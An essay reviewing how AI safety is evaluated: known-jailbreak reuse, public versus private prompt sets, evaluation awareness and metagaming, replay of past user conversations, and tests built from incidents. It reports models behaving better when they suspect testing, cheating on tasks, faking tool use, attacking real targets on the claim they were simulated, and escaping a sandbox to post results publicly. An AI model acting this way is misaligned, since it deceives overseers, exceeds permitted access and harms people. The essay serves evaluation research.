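Attacks that developers already know about are still worth running. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in May 2026. The model refused every harmful request in plain form. But a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a 100% success rate without any changes. The team estimated that using it took an attacker about 15 minutes.

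Testing the model against the jailbreaks that had worked on V3.2 would have caught this before release. Either DeepSeek did not run this attack or it released the model despite the result, and outsiders can't tell which. The mistake is harder to correct in an open-weight model because the developer can't patch copies already downloaded.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports a similar contrast. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under attack. A developer that tested only direct requests would have seen nearly perfect scores for both this model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two cases show that a model can refuse almost all direct requests and still have almost no resistance to an attack. They don't show how common this is, because FAR.AI may be more likely to write about dramatic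 failures.

A model that fails a test of old attacks is still vulnerable to a known method. Passing is much less informative, because the developer may only have trained on that method or added its wording to a filter. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched the exact versions of public techniques, so they adapted the techniques instead of copying them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lacked even those patches. Running each old attack in its original form and in a few altered versions would help show whether a fix covers more than the original wording.

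Old test suites also become saturated, meaning that they no longer separate good models from better ones. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page in a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, describes 995 prompts from old human attempts to break models. Testers have run them on 81 models, and AIMS now lists the benchmark as saturated. A developer can keep such prompts as a quick check, but should include more attacks that recently worked on its own previous model.

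Such a suite can include only attacks that the developer knows about. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A better reporting system would therefore improve tests of later models as well as repairs to current ones. Companies could train on some reported attacks and keep others for testing, though they would have to block the held-out attacks by other means in the meantime.

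### Public and private prompts

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as political bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. Gray Swan is among the partners that supported the accompanying list of risks, so the two projects aren't fully independent sources of evidence.

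Unlike FAR.AI's leaderboard, the index also gives credit for answering harmless requests about the same types of harm. It averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. If this were an ordinary weighted average with two-thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused everything would score 67, the same as a model that refused 70% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones. With a harmonic mean, which is zero if either rate is zero, the model that refused everything would score zero.

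Public prompts let anyone check whether the requests are harmful, repeat the test or try another judge. The audit that found requests for dating tips among supposedly harmful prompts was possible only because the prompts were public. But developers can also train on public prompts, by accident or on purpose. If an index weights its five parts equally and training on the four public ones raises each by 10 points, the index rises by 8 points even if the score on the fifth, adversarial part doesn't improve. Readers interested in generalisation therefore need to see the adversarial score separately.

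Private prompts reduce this risk, but readers have to trust the tester's choice of requests and grader. The developer of a hosted model can record the prompts, so the tester also needs to replace some of them regularly or use the sealed computing arrangement from the double-blind trial.

FORTRESS (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues), one of the evaluations in the index, contains 1,010 expert-written attack prompts, 500 of them public. Scale AI, the company behind it, keeps a private set to prevent contamination and pairs every attack with a harmless prompt to measure over-refusal.

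This split allows a check for leakage. If the two halves are equally hard, a model that wasn't trained on the public prompts should do about equally well on both. With around 500 prompts in each half and an attack success rate near 10%, a difference of more than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely to occur by chance. A smaller difference wouldn't rule out leakage, because experts wrote both halves to the same brief, and a model could learn their shared style from the public half and do better on both.

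### What developers disclose

Only a model's developer can say what the model was trained on, and the system card is an obvious place to say it. Developers have so far disclosed different parts of this information. Google describes who is allowed to see its tests, OpenAI has clarified which of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests it built after training, and Anthropic's researchers have named two released models that were trained on imitations of a test.

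To interpret a jailbreak score, a reader needs to know what access the testers had, when they ran the test and what it contained, all for the same test. The most useful addition would be a list of the attack families used in safety training and the sources of the prompts, including any organisation that also tests the finished model. It would also help to know whether filters were on during the test. Developers could disclose all of this without publishing any attacks, and outside testers could then report separate success rates for attack families that were included in the training and those that were not.

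Developers might reasonably object that a public list of trained families would also show attackers where to look for gaps. They could instead give the list to the tester in confidence, and the tester could publish the two rates without naming the families.

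## Test recognition and replayed user conversations

A developer can keep an attack family out of training, check carefully for leakage and still get a misleading result, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. An invented company, an exam-like format or a suspiciously convenient temptation may be enough for the model to recognise a test, even if it has never seen the prompt before. If it then behaves better than it would with a real user, its score overstates its safety.

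### When recognition distorts a score

Recognising a test doesn't by itself change the score. Suppose attacks succeed at a rate $a_s$ when the model suspects a test and $a_u$ when it doesn't. The model is suspicious in a share $s_{\text{test}}$ of test attacks and $s_{\text{use}}$ of real ones. If $a_s$ and $a_u$ are the same in tests and in use, then

$$\text{real rate}-\text{measured rate}=(s_{\text{test}}-s_{\text{use}})\,(a_u-a_s)$$

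In an invented example, attacks succeed 2% of the time when the model suspects a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If 90% of test attacks and 10% of real ones raise this suspicion, the test measures a 3.8% success rate, while the real rate is 18.2%. The two rates would match if real attacks raised suspicion as often as test attacks, or if suspicion did not affect the model's answers. The test would overestimate the real rate if suspicion made the model more likely to help.

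A high rate of test awareness is a reason to doubt a test score, but it can't show how wrong the score is, or whether it is too high or too low.

### Stated and unstated awareness

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers search this text for remarks about being tested. In March 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published joint work on a broader habit called metagaming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will check its code is metagaming, even if it reaches no conclusion about whether it is in training, in a test or in use.

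During reinforcement learning meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, metagaming rose in tests of both alignment and ability. In the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment scenarios. In the ability tests, that share stayed at zero. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, which also occurred in a scenario where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

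Later safety training had mixed effects. In a scenario where the model can falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Penalising such remarks in training wouldn't settle the question, because a model could learn to omit them without changing its behaviour.

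Recent models are much more suspicious of being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, only about 12 of every 300 runs are free of the suspicion, and those may come from unusual scenarios, so a tester can learn little about how the model behaves when it isn't suspicious by comparing the two groups. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

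Anthropic also looks for awareness inside the model, using tools that interpret its internal activity. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the results for Mythos 5.2. A judge scored each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36% and Mythos 5.1 in 35%. The 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests and measure different things, since a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, which may have been safer than usual in some cases and riskier in others.

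### Experiments that change the model's suspicion

Measuring how suspicion affects behaviour requires changing how suspicious the model is while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns of internal activity. When it suppressed a pattern linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more (Hobbhahn, 2025, in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). This is good evidence that some of the model's good behaviour in the tests depended on suspicion. But a model might use the same pattern to notice a real scam or jailbreak, so suppressing it could also weaken useful caution.

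A method that takes less work is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The work covers only one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

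By contrast, all six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, did worse in tests than in real use. The study compared similar decisions in the two settings, made when agents met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, and true and false descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

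The two results may be compatible. peralice's added line mentioned agent behaviour, so it revealed part of the test's purpose as well as its existence. Fable 5.2 may also respond differently from the models in the OpenAI study. Either way, testers should record what a model thinks the test is for, because a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of obedience may behave worse than usual.

A model can even use its suspicion that a situation is simulated as an excuse for harmful behaviour. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran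 the exercise in simulated copies. The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an article on the technology news site XenoSpectrum.

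### Jailbreak tests and extreme inputs

None of these experiments measured jailbreaks, and the results don't carry over directly. Most of them gave the model an opportunity to misbehave that it could take or ignore. A jailbreak test contains a harmful request, and a model that suspects a test can refuse it. If real attacks look as odd as the test prompts, the model will refuse those too, and users get the protection that the test measured, even if the model refused for a mistaken reason. In that case, $s_{\text{test}}$ and $s_{\text{use}}$ in the formula are equal. Single-message attacks that testers copy from real users probably come close to this case.

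The distortion is likely to be worse in agent tasks, where tests often contain invented emails, empty folders and fictional companies, while real attacks arrive amid someone's ordinary work. It may also grow over time, because an adaptive attacker keeps whatever wording works. If suspicion leads the model to refuse, that wording will tend to arouse less suspicion, and a static test suite would then overstate the model's resistance to such an attacker.

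A model that thinks it is being tested can also behave less safely than it otherwise would. It may take a dangerous chemistry question for part of an exam, for example, and answer it to score well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can correctly recognise an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction.

Extreme inputs make test recognition a bigger problem. Testers use them to find weaknesses that ordinary prompts miss, but few users hold a conversation of several hundred messages in a rare language and then ask for the answer in a strange format. If the model refuses, training may have generalised to long conversations and rare languages, or the model may have refused only because the prompt looked artificial. Testers can send matched harmless requests in the same format to help distinguish these explanations.

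Testers can also make extreme inputs more realistic by starting from real conversations. For example, they could take a long conversation from a consenting user and replace only the last message with an attack. A separate model can then try to tell edited conversations from untouched ones. If it does no better than chance on harmless edits, the editing itself probably leaves few clues.

A developer could directly measure how suspicion affects refusals by running each attack three times: unmodified, with a note that it is part of a test, and with a note explaining what the test measures. If attack success drops sharply with either note, the unmodified score probably depends on how artificial the prompts look. An unchanged success rate is only weak reassurance for a model like Mythos 5.2, which may have suspected a test even without the notes.

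### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI avoids most of the artificiality by testing new models on conversations that users have already had. It calls the method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper that OpenAI released in June 2026, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
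2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real service.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, then count how often each occurs. The rates are forecasts for the released model.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

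The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the company removed identifying information first. The sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

Replayed conversations look much more like real use than other tests. The team had GPT-5.2 continue its own past conversations, then compared the results with real traffic and existing tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript was a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for metagaming and for statements that it was in an alignment test.

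| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Competition maths questions | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily think about being tested. When asked directly, the model identified nearly all of the maths questions as tests, but it rarely reasoned about oversight while solving them. The judging model relied mostly on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file with a typical test name, and testers can remove these.

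The comparison didn't include a jailbreak suite, so it can't show how easily models recognise one. GPT-5.2 also continued conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. But a new model continues conversations that another model began, and might notice the change in style.

### How accurate the forecasts were

On March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by the model, ranging from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses these new forecasts, which the team made without seeing the outcomes but finished only after the release.

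In the widely quoted result, replay was right 92% of the time about whether a behaviour would become more or less common, counting only behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right 54% of the time. These percentages come from only 13 changes, pooled over three releases and limited to categories of disallowed content.

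| Direction of change in disallowed content | Replay correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5-fold, three releases | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All changes, three releases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Changes of at least 1.5-fold, GPT-5.4 only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Only the last row is limited to the release with blind forecasts. The team analysed the other two releases afterwards. In the top row, three of the six errors by the challenging prompts concern extremist content. Every model scored zero on the prompts in that category, so they couldn't predict a change in either direction. Replay did better partly because the challenging prompts no longer distinguished between the models there.

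The main registered hypothesis, that replay would estimate GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's, failed. Replay did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error on the registered measure was no lower. It was closer on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold and on three of the nine whose rates changed less. This helps explain the failure, but a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change.

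Replay gave a better estimate than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories. Williams and colleagues corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirming their hypothesis.

Across the releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work. The worst forecast, off by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, the team used GPT-5.4 to replay its own user conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came more from differences between the simulation and the real service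 than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The forecasts most relevant to jailbreaks are those about helping with crime. GPT-5.2 gave disallowed help with violent wrongdoing in 24.9 of every 100,000 replies. Replay predicted 15.9 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was also 15.9. These rates include replies to ordinary messages, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed. A rate of 15.9 would mean that attacks succeed 10% of the time if 159 of every 100,000 messages were attacks seeking such help, but only 1% of the time if 1,590 were.

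A developer could get an attack success rate from user traffic by first identifying the attacks in it. The developer could then sort the attacks by whether their family appeared in safety training, and replay them on the model from before and after that training. This would give the four success rates needed to support a claim of generalisation. The developer would have to reserve these conversations in advance, since conversations from users who share their data might otherwise be used for training.

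### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would give 50%.

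*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the work to five OpenAI models. WildChat was too old to include many current uses, but replaying its conversations still revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though no earlier model was known to do this. Replaying old conversations can therefore reveal new faults in a model.

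Some errors were much larger than the average. The estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the actual value 95% of the time. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agent work, such as claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, so attacks that build up over a long conversation will be scarce. Any attacks in the sample were aimed at GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

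Public data allows the same replay for rival companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit with invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models, though. Sheahan and Carroll also suspect that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as complying too readily, and that their agreement may be weak evidence about rare, serious ones. Like any public test, WildChat could also end up in training data.

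### Attacks that replay misses

Replay can measure only what past users brought up. In OpenAI's experiments, it couldn't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This would help with rare attacks, but not with attacks that nobody has tried yet or abilities that only the new model has.

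Replay also gives the attacker no chance to adapt, so a final suite needs fresh adaptive attacks as well. Each conversation reflects how a user responded to the old model, and the new model writes only one reply. If the old model complied immediately, the user had no reason to try anything cleverer, and if the new model refuses, nobody follows up. OpenAI found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates. That may be true for average rates of misbehaviour but not for jailbreaks, where a persistent attacker matters more than a typical user.

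Agent tasks are harder to replay because an agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one task, and the files and websites it relied on have often changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools' replies. This second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only connections to outside services.

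To check the realism, a third model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, which is about what guessing would give. OpenAI had tuned the instructions of both the imitating model and the judging model over eight rounds, so a fresh or more capable judge might still find differences. The original conversation also helps less when the new model acts quite differently from the old one. A jailbroken agent is likely to do so, and this kind of test may therefore be least realistic for jailbreaks.

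### Tests built from real incidents

Realistic tests can also come from a model's known failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted computing environment to post results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only on an internal channel.

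OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Anthropic had seen much less benefit outside the test from imitation blackmail tests. OpenAI's tests may have helped more because the incidents came from the kind of work the model went back to doing. But OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, added monitors that review a whole task, and gave users more control, so the separate effect of the incident tests is unknown.

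When the company replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. The model did not always repeat its earlier actions, so each situation needs many runs. Järviniemi and colleagues' copies of the AISI exercise are further complicated because the model was right to think that the people were simulated, whereas it was wrong in the original incident.

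Once a developer uses an incident test to guide a repair, they have in effect trained on it, so it needs to be replaced in the final suite, like any other attack used for repair. Later incidents with different causes can replace it. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise the more worrying possibility that repeated repairs could favour models that misbehave only where they expect no monitoring over models whose failures are easy to see. Companies find incidents through monitoring, turn them into tests and improve their models against those tests. Few failures that occur only where a model expects no monitoring will enter this cycle.
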